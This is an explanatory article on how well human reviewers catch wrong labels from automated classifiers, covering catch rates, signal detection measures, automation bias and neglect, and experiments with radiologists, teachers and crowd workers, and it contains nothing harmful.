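# Human Review of Automated Classifiers: Whether People Catch Wrong Labels, and How Visible Errors Change Reliance

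## Reviewing machine labels: the task and its measures

A classifier is a computer system that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a letter or a chest scan, to one of a fixed set of categories. The assigned category is called the label, though a label can also be a figure the system extracts from a document or a score it gives an essay. Classifiers make mistakes, so many organisations have a person check the labels before anyone acts on them. This reviewer sees both the input and the label, and may accept the label, flag it as wrong or replace it. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk applications (Peters and Scharlau, 2025, *Interacting with fallible AI*). The value of the check depends on whether reviewers notice wrong labels and accept correct ones.

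An insurance company might use a classifier to sort a thousand scanned letters into complaints, claims and enquiries. An employee then opens each letter, looks at the label, and either accepts it or picks another category. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes this as pre-annotation. Companies use it to prepare training data for self-driving cars and to find misinformation online, and it can cut weeks of labelling to days. Radiologists do much the same when they review scans that software has marked, as do content moderators when they judge posts that a system has flagged as hate speech. In grading, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a workplace test whose automated marker refers the points it cannot settle to a person. Radiologists have years of training and online annotators may have only a few minutes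 of instruction, but both must decide whether to accept each label.

### Four possible outcomes

A label is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or flags it. That gives four outcomes. Suppose the classifier got 100 of the thousand letters wrong, and the employee's decisions came out like this:

| | Label is wrong (100 letters) | Label is right (900 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 60 | 90 |
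| Reviewer accepts it | 40 | 810 |

Two rates summarise the table. The catch rate is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The wrongful flag rate is the share of right labels that the reviewer flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. The share of flags that were justified, here 60 out of 150, or 40%, is useful for planning the work that follows a flag, but it is a poor measure of the reviewer because it depends heavily on how many errors the classifier made.

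Annotation research has its own names for these quantities. Beck and colleagues define "undercorrection" as the share of wrong labels that the annotator marks as correct, which is one minus the catch rate. "Overcorrection" is the share of right labels that the annotator marks as incorrect, which is the wrongful flag rate. In the example, undercorrection is 40% and overcorrection is 10%. The names are a little misleading because both measures count only the annotator's verdicts, not whether the annotator replaces a wrong label with the right one. An employee who sees that a letter is not an enquiry may still file it as a claim when it is a complaint. Rejecting a wrong label automatically identifies the right one only when there are two categories.

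Filling in the table requires knowing which labels are wrong, and in ordinary work nobody does. Researchers therefore use inputs that experts have already labelled with care, or plant the errors themselves. Peh and colleagues, for instance, have a program insert mistakes into an AI's draft before a candidate checks it. Agreement between reviewers is a risky substitute for known correct labels. Beck and colleagues warn that it may overstate quality when several annotators have seen the same suggestions, since they can all follow the same wrong label.

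### Why overall accuracy misleads

Accuracy is the share of all labels, right and wrong, on which the reviewer gave the right verdict. It can be higher for a reviewer who reads nothing than for one who catches most of the wrong labels. The employee above flagged 60 wrong labels and accepted 810 right ones, for an accuracy of 870 out of 1,000, or 87%. A colleague who accepted all 1,000 labels without opening a letter would be right about the 900 correct ones and score 90%.

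The reason is in the formula. If e is the share of labels that are wrong, then

accuracy = e × catch rate + (1 − e) × (1 − wrongful flag rate).

With e at 10%, the catch rate carries a tenth of the weight. Going from catching nothing to catching everything adds ten points at most, and a wrongful flag rate of 11% is enough to cancel the gain. If the classifier had been wrong on half the letters, the same careful employee would have scored 75% and the colleague 50%. Neither person's behaviour has changed between the two cases. (At a high enough classifier accuracy, review like the employee's spoils more labels than it repairs, but that is a separate matter from whether the employee can tell good labels from bad.)

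Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when annotators' behaviour changes. When Beck and colleagues required annotators to supply the right value for anything they flagged, undercorrection went up, overcorrection went down, and accuracy rose only from 66% to 68%.

The catch rate alone is no better as a score, since a reviewer who flags every label catches 100% of the wrong ones. Peh and colleagues reason that scoring only the errors caught rewards suspicion, so they also place true but surprising statements next to the planted errors in their test and score whether the candidate leaves the true ones alone.

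### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory uses both rates together. Psychologists apply it to tasks in which a person must decide, from uncertain evidence, whether something is present. In label review, the thing to detect is an error in the label. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

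The model assumes that reading a letter with its label gives the reviewer an impression, weak or strong, that the label is wrong. This impression is stronger on average when the label is wrong, but some right labels give a stronger impression than some wrong ones. The standard version assumes that the strength of the impression follows one bell curve for right labels and another of the same width for wrong labels. The reviewer sets a threshold and flags every label whose impression exceeds it.

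Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the peaks. Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(wrongful flag rate)

c = −½ [z(catch rate) + z(wrongful flag rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive above that and negative below. For the employee in the example, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. That makes d′ 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53, and c half of 1.28 − 0.25, or about 0.51.

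A d′ of zero means that the reviewer flags right and wrong labels equally often, and so cannot tell them apart at all. Higher values mean better discrimination. A c of zero means no lean either way. A positive c, like the employee's, means that the reviewer leans towards accepting and flags only when the impression is fairly strong, while a negative c means a lean towards flagging. Running the formulas backwards shows what happens when one number changes and the other stays put:

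| Reviewer | d′ | c | Wrong labels flagged (of 100) | Right labels flagged (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | 1.53 | 0.51 | 60 | 90 | 87% |
| Same eye, more suspicious | 1.53 | 0 | 78 | 199 | 78% |
| Better eye, same lean | 2.50 | 0.51 | 77 | 35 | 94% |

The second and third reviewers have almost the same catch rate, but the suspicious one makes more than a hundred extra wrongful flags, while the one who is better at telling right labels from wrong ones makes fewer than before. Accuracy can change because a checker has become better at telling right from wrong or because the checker has become more suspicious, and the two call for opposite responses from a designer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models that check other models' work, and it holds equally for people.

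d′ depends on the material under review as well as the reviewer's skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates the cues a situation offers from the overseer's ability to pick them out. For example, a blurred scan lowers d′ even for an excellent radiologist.

How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how common wrong labels are and how harmful each kind of reviewing mistake is. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule, which sets the threshold by multiplying two ratios: right labels to wrong ones, and the stakes in handling a right label properly to the stakes in handling a wrong one. The example has nine right labels for each wrong one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best criterion for someone with the employee's d′ is about 1.43, and a reviewer who adopted it would flag only 25 of the 100 wrong labels, along with 13 right ones. If missing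 an error is nine times as harmful as wrongly flagging a right label, the best criterion drops to zero. The employee's actual criterion of 0.51 fits a job in which a missed error is about four times as harmful as a wrongful flag. A low catch rate can therefore result from a sensible policy for a low-stakes task, but judging whether it does requires knowing how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

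When a reviewer flags none or all of the labels in one column, the rate is 0 or 1 and z becomes infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a count to the flags and one to the column total. This keeps z finite but can mislead when the columns differ in size. For example, the colleague who accepted all thousand letters unread would get a d′ of about 0.68, despite not having distinguished wrong labels from correct ones at all. Reviewers' raw counts should therefore be checked when the data are very lopsided.

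The sign of c also depends on which responses count as hits and false alarms. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory but counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. This leaves the formula for d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a negative c in that paper means a readiness to accept advice. Its analysis of ten datasets, with more than 41,000 human decisions, shows why it is useful to measure d′ and c separately. On hotel reviews that might be fake, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%, so people would have gained simply by accepting more of its labels. On the sentiment of book reviews, people (88%) and the AI (84%) were both good, and people's lean was already close to neutral. A real gain there required people to get better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

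### Reliance, automation bias and trust

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final answer follows the system's label. The employee accepted 850 of the thousand labels, so reliance was 85%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the employee was right to accept them. Overreliance is accepting labels that are wrong (40 of the 100), and underreliance is rejecting labels that are right (90 of the 900). These numbers are invented, but real ones can be similar. Peters and Scharlau had 131 people classify images with advice from a simulated AI. Participants departed from 54.8% of the wrong classifications and 14.5% of the right ones. If each departure counts as a flag, the pooled figures give a d′ of about 1.18 and a c of about 0.47.

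A person who follows a label may have reached the same answer alone, so agreement does not always show that the label influenced them. Peters and Scharlau therefore had participants first classify the images without advice, and also counted how often they switched from their own answer to a different one given by the AI. This comparison is not possible when reviewers go through a set of letters only once, with the labels already attached.

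Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of checking it oneself. It is one cause of overreliance, and people often confuse the two. A reviewer who accepts a wrong label without reading the letter shows automation bias. A reviewer who reads the letter closely, compares it with the label and still misses the error accepts a wrong label for lack of evidence or skill. The four-way table puts both in the same cell. Peh and colleagues use "over-reliance" more narrowly, to mean a criterion too lenient for the stakes, which excludes the careful reader who could not see the error. The broader sense is safer when only a count of accepted errors is available.

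These ideas are older than modern AI and come from research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse (overreliance on automation) from disuse (neglect or underuse of it), and traced much disuse to false alarms. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together research on automation bias and complacency, which earlier work had mostly treated separately. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost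 the benefit of them.

Lee and See also distinguished trust from reliance. They defined trust as the attitude that a system will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose by it, whereas reliance is a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill also affect it. An employee with 800 letters left at four in the afternoon may accept labels from a classifier they distrust, and a careful employee may check every label from a classifier they think is excellent. Lee and See called trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Because trust and reliance differ, researchers measure them in different ways. Peters and Scharlau asked participants to rate their trust on a seven-point scale at intervals, and measured reliance from the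 classifications participants made.

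## Whether reviewers notice wrong labels and correct them

Correcting a wrong label takes three steps. An employee who opens a letter wrongly filed as an enquiry has to notice the error, decide to overrule the classifier, and choose the right category. The catch rate covers the first two steps, since a reviewer who flags a label has done both. The extra work of replacing the label can make people flag less often, as Beck and colleagues found when they required annotators to supply the right value.

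The share of wrong labels that end up right is a product:

corrected share = share noticed × share of those overruled × share of those replaced correctly

Suppose a reviewer notices 80 of 100 wrong labels, overrules the classifier on 60 of those and picks the right category for 48. The reviewer succeeds at least 75% of the time at each step, but 52 of the labels are still wrong at the end. Most experiments record only the final answer, so they can't show which step caused a poor result. A few recent experiments with teachers and radiologists measure the steps separately, at least in part.

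### Noticing the error

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked reviewers for their own answer and, separately, whether they agreed with the system's label. EduPanel is a set of language models that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on ten such points without help. They then saw the system's scores and its reasons, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with others at least two points away. They kept only errors that a viewer could verify from the video, which left 26. They instructed the reviewers to "verify, don't copy", but did not tell them that some scores were fake.

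If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. That gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The experts were nearly as sensitive as the participants who classified images for Peters and Scharlau (d′ of about 1.18), but they leaned further towards accepting. The 44% depends on this cutoff, which treats an expert who chose the middle of the agreement scale as having missed the error. In a comparison that needs no cutoff, a randomly picked planted error got a lower agreement rating than a randomly picked correct score 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

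The experts caught larger errors more often, but the difference was smaller than one might expect. They flagged 29% of the planted scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. A four-point error spans the whole scale, so the experts missed almost half of the cases where a top score should have been a bottom one, or the reverse.

These experts faced no penalty for disagreeing and did not have to act on their disagreement, so the low catch rate probably comes mostly from failing to notice errors. Reviewers can miss an error because they lack the knowledge to recognize it. In one unplanted error from the same videos, the narrator of a biology video placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts had rated the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they did not know enough to judge. EduPanel flagged the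 mistake. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that required outside knowledge, so the same experts would probably catch less than 44% of errors like this one.

Reviewers may also miss wrong labels because they look less. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme as they read 60 mammograms, first unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial detection software. Among the cancers that the software failed to mark, the median share that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also fixated on points in the image slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47, but it is hard to say how much of the 32-point drop this small change explains. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that viewing changed only on mammograms where the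 software was wrong. However, the set had only six mammograms on which the software correctly marked nothing, too few to tell whether readers look less whenever it marks nothing.

### Overruling the label

An experimenter can study overruling separately from noticing by making the error obvious. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student exercise in their own subject, with five answers marked right or wrong and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to see either four right answers, which made 8 the fair grade and 5 too harsh, or one right answer, which made 2 the fair grade and 5 too lenient. They also randomly told each teacher that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system, though they had chosen it themselves. The teacher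 then entered a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Proposed grade of 5/10 | Fair grade | Distance if left alone | Average distance, colleague's name | Average distance, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 3 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 3 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from an AI rather than a colleague. The raw difference was 0.20 points. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties, Goulas and colleagues estimate a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is 22% of the distance when the grade was attributed to a colleague. They found no significant difference for the lenient grade, but the confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect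 as large as the one for the harsh grade.

The paper's main finding is the difference between the labels, but the more striking result is how much of the error remained under both, even though teachers had the marked answers in front of them. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been three points off. On average, teachers who saw the harsh grade ended up about half that far off (46% with a colleague's name, 53% with the AI label), and those who saw the lenient grade about 60% as far off. A colleague's wrong grade influenced teachers nearly as much as an AI's, so most of the problem here has little to do with how teachers regard AI.

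Deference may not explain all of that distance, however. No group graded the exercise without seeing a proposed grade, so we can't tell what grade these teachers would have given on their own. A teacher might well think that a pupil with one right answer out of five deserves more than a 2. Several wrote in comments at the end of the survey that grading should take account of illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances. The stakes were also low, since the reward for taking part was a 50-cent donation to charity. These points apply equally to both labels, so they weaken the claim about how much error survived more than the claim about the AI label.

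The experiment gives good evidence that the AI label made teachers stay closer to harsh grades in this setting, but the paper's explanation is less convincing. It proposes that the label made the grader seem more competent, so teachers were less willing to change the grade. In its statistical analysis, perceived ability accounts for 0.218 of the 0.300 points. But the same teachers rated the AI grader as *less* able than the human one, for harsh grades as well as lenient ones. The effect through perceived ability is the label's effect on the ability rating multiplied by the relationship between that rating and the remaining distance. If the AI label lowered the rating, the product can be positive only if lower ratings went with larger distances, which is the opposite of the paper's explanation. The teachers also rated the grader after entering their own grade, so the ratings may partly reflect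 what they had just done.

An AI label does not always have this effect. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examined a system in which a second reader reviews the first reader's opinion of a mammogram. When the first opinion was wrong, second readers had roughly twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from an AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly identified. These readers differ from the Greek teachers in almost every way, including the task, the training and the consequences of a mistake, and it would be unwise to assume that people in general defer more to a machine than to a colleague.

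Trainee radiologists sometimes categorised a breast finding correctly but still followed the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 residents read 15 invented breast imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each case had one version with a correct estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each resident saw only one version. The residents assigned a category from BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is, and then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine annual scan. When the AI was wrong, they assigned the right category in 93 of 150 evaluations. In 18 of those 93 (19.4%), they still recommended the step that the AI's wrong estimate implied.

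The residents rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5, and the median was 4 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong, so many had evidently sensed that something was off. The paper reports that the reverse pattern, a wrong category with the right recommendation, was rare, at 4.3% of evaluations. But its counts by type of case imply at least 13 out of 150, or about 9%, so the claim that the failure runs mostly in one direction is shaky. The residents also read text rather than images, and the reference answers were two radiologists' consensus on cases that a language model had written.

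Practising radiologists have also changed correct answers to wrong ones on an AI's advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists read some images before seeing the AI's recommendation and others after. When they read first and then saw a deliberately wrong recommendation, they changed a correct reading to match it in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). When they saw the recommendation first, they followed it in 65 of 180 (36.1%), so reading the image first evidently did little to stop them following wrong advice.

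Not every such change was a lapse. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI knows that one of them is wrong, but not which one. If the AI is usually the better reader, deferring to it is often sensible. It was a mistake in these cases because the researchers had deliberately made the advice wrong. The teachers in Greece had less excuse, since the list of marked answers was enough to show whether the AI was right.

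### Supplying the right answer

When there are more than two categories, a reviewer who rightly overrules a label can still replace it with another wrong one. Researchers have studied the choice of replacement much less than noticing and overruling, but some of the same experiments are relevant to it.

The experts who reviewed EduPanel rarely changed their own scores, whatever they thought of the system's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the system's score was a planted error, and 17% where it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without revising their rating. This is less of a failure than it sounds, because each expert had already given a score before seeing the system's, and had good reason to keep it if they distrusted the system's. When experts did revise a rating after seeing a planted error, only 17% of their revisions moved towards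 the false score and away from the reference score.

The accuracy of the experts' own ratings matters more. On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' unaided ratings differed from the reference by an average of 0.87 points, on a scale four points long. The experts also agreed only moderately with one another. The researcher who set the reference scores had read the system's comments, which may have moved those scores closer to the system's. An expert who correctly rejects a planted score therefore replaces it with their own judgement, which is often about a point off. If the organisation stores only the final score, it also loses the record of the expert's disagreement, which could have prompted a second review.

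The early-stage residents in the breast imaging experiment had a similar difficulty. They put cancers in the correct group of BI-RADS categories only 44% of the time even when the AI's estimate was right, and 16% of the time when it was wrong. Ignoring the AI would have removed the bad advice but not given them the skill to choose the right category. Reviewers can also correct a numerical grade only partway. A Greek teacher who raised the harsh 5 to a 6 overruled it but still left the pupil two points short. The averages do not distinguish teachers who did this from teachers who left the 5 in place.

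### How far wrong suggestions pull radiologists

The best-known experiment on wrong AI suggestions measures noticing and correcting errors together. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested category was right for the first ten mammograms, a training set, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

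| Radiologists | Read correctly when the suggestion was right | Read correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists performed almost identically with correct suggestions but differently with wrong ones. Even the most experienced radiologists read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

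The drop from about 80% to 20% could overstate the effect of the AI's suggestions, because some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult in any case. Diagnostic Imaging's coverage of the experiment noted that the researchers had not compared these readings with readings made without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they work with a real product. A 30% error rate straight after ten flawless cases would also be unusual in a clinic.

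Newer experiments include readings without AI, and their results are more mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The marks changed the judgments of the least experienced readers far more than those of the most experienced, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain because each group supplied only 30 readings per condition. The results suggest that some experts can disregard a false mark entirely.

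In a study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents who read invented reports also differed by experience. Those in their first three years chose the right management 77.3% of the time when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. For those who had completed their breast imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

However, experience gave the British screening readers little protection when the software missed a cancer. They had a median of 14 years in the job, but their sensitivity on those cases still fell by 32 percentage points. On mammograms with false marks, their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one healthy mammogram on which six of the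 ten readers had marked a suspicious area unaided. With the software on, only two did, although it displayed three marks. The marks' low suspicion scores, of 35% and 10%, may have reassured the readers, who were also seeing the images for the second time.

All of these experiments contain far more errors than ordinary work does. Of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues used, 28 came with wrong software output. When the share of errors is closer to that in ordinary work, AI support can improve overall performance even if the wrong suggestions do harm. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support than without it.

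### Too little weight on good predictions

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and keep their own view when the AI's is better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran the largest experiment on this, with 227 professional radiologists. They planted no errors. The radiologists read real chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from an academic AI system released in 2019, and estimated the probability that each condition was present. Some readings also came with the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the study used the combined opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer for each case.

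The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have done better still. Yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average with the AI's predictions than without them, even though seeing a prediction moved their own probabilities about 18% closer to it. Clinical history, which the AI didn't have, cut their average error by 4%.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence perfectly. They described each radiologist's final judgement with an equation in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

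final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A perfect reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own reading (d), counting as evidence from the AI only what it adds to their own reading. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. The paper calls this automation neglect.

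The AI's advice sometimes made readings worse because radiologists treated its prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although both come from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight wastes good advice, but it cannot explain this harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction and stops short is no worse off than before.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%, then the AI predicts 30%. If the radiologist treats the prediction as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds of the condition by about 3.9, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's answer rises from 20% to just under 30%. But the AI probably based its prediction on the same shadow. If it normally predicts 50% for shadows like this one, then 30% is weak evidence against the condition,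 and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate instead of raising it.

When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it gave higher probabilities on average than those who did not, whereas a perfect reasoner would have given lower ones. According to the model, radiologists who treated the AI as independent would have moved in the wrong direction on 22.5% of assessments, and the AI's help did increase their error on these. On another 25.1%, they would have moved in the right direction without going too far, and their error fell. On the remaining 52.4%, they might have overshot, and their error rose slightly. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average effect was close to zero.

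The equation describes the radiologists as a group, but individuals varied a good deal, and 48% of them improved on average with the AI. The estimates also cannot show whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

### How both failures can be true

Radiologists followed wrong suggestions in one experiment and paid too little attention to good ones in another. The same person can do both within a single batch of cases, without changing habits. For example, a radiologist might check 1,000 scans for a single condition with the help of a classifier that labels the condition as present or absent. The classifier is right on 90% of the scans. The radiologist alone would be right on 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. When the two disagree, the radiologist can't tell which of them is right and sides with the classifier half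 of the time.

| | Number of scans | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 630 |
| Classifier right, radiologist wrong | 270 | 135 |
| Classifier wrong, radiologist right | 70 | 35 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

This radiologist accepts 65 of the classifier's 100 wrong labels, 30 because they made the same mistake and 35 because they deferred to it. They also reject 135 of its 900 right labels. An experimenter who planted errors and looked only at the wrong labels would correctly report serious overreliance. Another who compared overall accuracy would find that the radiologist's final answers were 80% accurate and the classifier's 90%, and would also be correct to report that the radiologist had failed to use a more accurate system.

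Planted errors cannot reveal the value of good advice that people turn down, unless the researchers also measure what happens when the advice is right. An average over real cases can likewise hide a great deal of harm. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it was unsure. They needed to follow it more closely on the former cases and less on the latter, and a general instruction to trust the AI more, or less, would have helped with one group at the expense of the other. (The paper itself favours giving most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone.)

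The imaginary radiologist faces the same problem. Always accepting the classifier's label would raise accuracy to 90% but catch none of its errors, while always keeping their own would catch 70 of the 100 errors but leave accuracy at 70%. To do better than the classifier alone, the radiologist has to correct more labels among the 70 scans where only they are right than they wrongly overrule among the 270 where only the classifier is right. When the two disagree, the radiologist must therefore be nearly four times as likely to overrule the classifier if it is wrong as if it is right.

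## Error salience: which wrong labels are easy to see

To overrule a classifier mainly when it is wrong, a reviewer must be able to tell when it is wrong. Error salience is how easily a reviewer who looks at the input and the label can see that the label is wrong. An employee will immediately notice a birthday card filed as an insurance claim, but a claim filed under the wrong type of policy may look normal. The definition specifies a reviewer who looks because someone who accepts labels without reading them will miss even obvious errors. Salience also depends on what the reviewer knows, so a radiologist can spot a wrong label on a scan that a layperson would miss.

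### Difficulty, harm and surprise

Item difficulty is how often people mislabel an item when they work without help. An error on a difficult item can still be salient. For example, a letter that demands a payment and complains about the delay is difficult to file because it could be a claim or a complaint, but if the classifier files it as an enquiry, almost any employee can see that the label is wrong.

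The harm an error does is also separate from how easy it is to see. The misfiled birthday card wastes a minute of the company's time. If the system gets one digit wrong when extracting a bank account number from a letter, the payment may go to a stranger, yet the wrong number looks much like the right one.

How much a wrong label surprises a reviewer depends on what the reviewer expects of the classifier. If the classifier has been labelling complaints as enquiries all week, the next such mistake will not surprise the reviewer, but it is as easy to see as the first one.

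Psychologists often use "salience" more broadly. According to the summary in *Salience in Second Language Acquisition*, a stimulus can be salient because it is intense, because people have learned that it matters, or because it violates their expectations. Models of visual attention tend to treat these factors separately. The SEEV model, which *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* applies to anaesthesia, predicts where people look from salience, effort, expectancy and value. In label review, how surprising an error is falls under expectancy, and how harmful it is falls under value. Surprise and harm may affect how hard a reviewer looks, but they don't make an error visible.

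### Errors on easy and undecidable sentences

With only two categories, difficulty and salience go together, because seeing that "jacket" is wrong means seeing that "laptop" is right. Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, used such a task to vary how visible a classifier's errors were without changing its accuracy. They took sentences that people had written about a jacket or laptop they wanted to buy, so the right label was certain even when the sentence was vague. At least ten crowd workers then labelled each sentence without help, and the researchers picked three kinds:

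- easy sentences, which every worker labelled correctly, such as "it needs to have lots of pockets and a hood too";
- difficult sentences, which about 70–80% labelled correctly, such as "easy to care for, that is, to clean and to store";
- undecidable sentences, which about 40–60% labelled correctly, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one" (the writer wanted a laptop).

In the main experiment, 225 other people each read 30 labelled sentences and said whether each label was correct. They received no feedback, and the researchers did not tell them who or what had assigned the labels. Four groups of 45 saw the same sentences, of which ten were easy, ten difficult and ten undecidable. For three of these groups, eight of the 30 labels were wrong, an accuracy of 73%. All eight errors were on easy sentences for one group, on difficult sentences for another and on undecidable sentences for the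 third. The fourth group saw only correct labels.

Afterwards, participants estimated what percentage of the labels had been right. The average estimate was 66% when the errors were on easy sentences, 73% when they were on difficult ones, and 78% when they were on undecidable ones. The group that saw no errors estimated 82%. Eight errors thus lowered the average estimate by 16 points when they were on easy sentences and by only 4 points when they were on undecidable ones, although they lowered the classifier's actual accuracy by 27 points in each case.

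The paper reports how often participants agreed with the labels in each set of ten sentences, and approximate catch rates follow from that. In the set that contained the errors, eight labels were wrong and two were right, so

agreement = 0.8 × (1 − catch rate) + 0.2 × agreement with right labels.

The rate of agreement with right labels comes from the two groups whose wrong labels were on other sentences, since they saw these ten sentences labeled correctly. On the difficult sentences, those groups agreed with 91% and 90% of the labels, an average of 90.5%. The group that saw wrong labels on these sentences agreed with 58%. Right labels made up 20% of what that group saw, so they account for 0.2 × 90.5, or 18.1 points, of its agreement. Dividing the remaining 39.9 points by 0.8, the share of labels that were wrong, gives an acceptance rate of about 50%, so participants caught about half of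 the wrong labels.

| Sentences with the errors | Agreement, eight of ten labels wrong | Agreement, all ten labels right | Catch rate | Wrongful flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 21% | 99.5% | about 99% | under 1% |
| Difficult | 58% | 90.5% | about 50% | about 10% |
| Undecidable | 67% | 79% | about 36% | about 21% |

These catch rates assume that participants treated the two right labels in the set as the other groups did.

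Participants flagged 36% of the wrong labels on undecidable sentences, but these catches were guesses that happened to be right, because such sentences contain almost nothing that could show a label to be wrong. Participants also flagged 21% of the right labels on the same sentences. The gap may mean that some sentences hinted slightly at one product. With only ten or so workers labelling each sentence, such a hint could easily go unnoticed.

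Several participants said they agreed with the label when in doubt. One wrote that many phrases "could have been applied to either so I answered affirmatively" unless the label obviously did not fit. The figures for difficult sentences support this. Crowd workers who labelled these sentences without help were right about 75% of the time. If the participants had been equally accurate and had flagged every label that differed from their own answer, they would have flagged about 75% of the wrong labels and 25% of the right ones. They actually flagged 50% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones.

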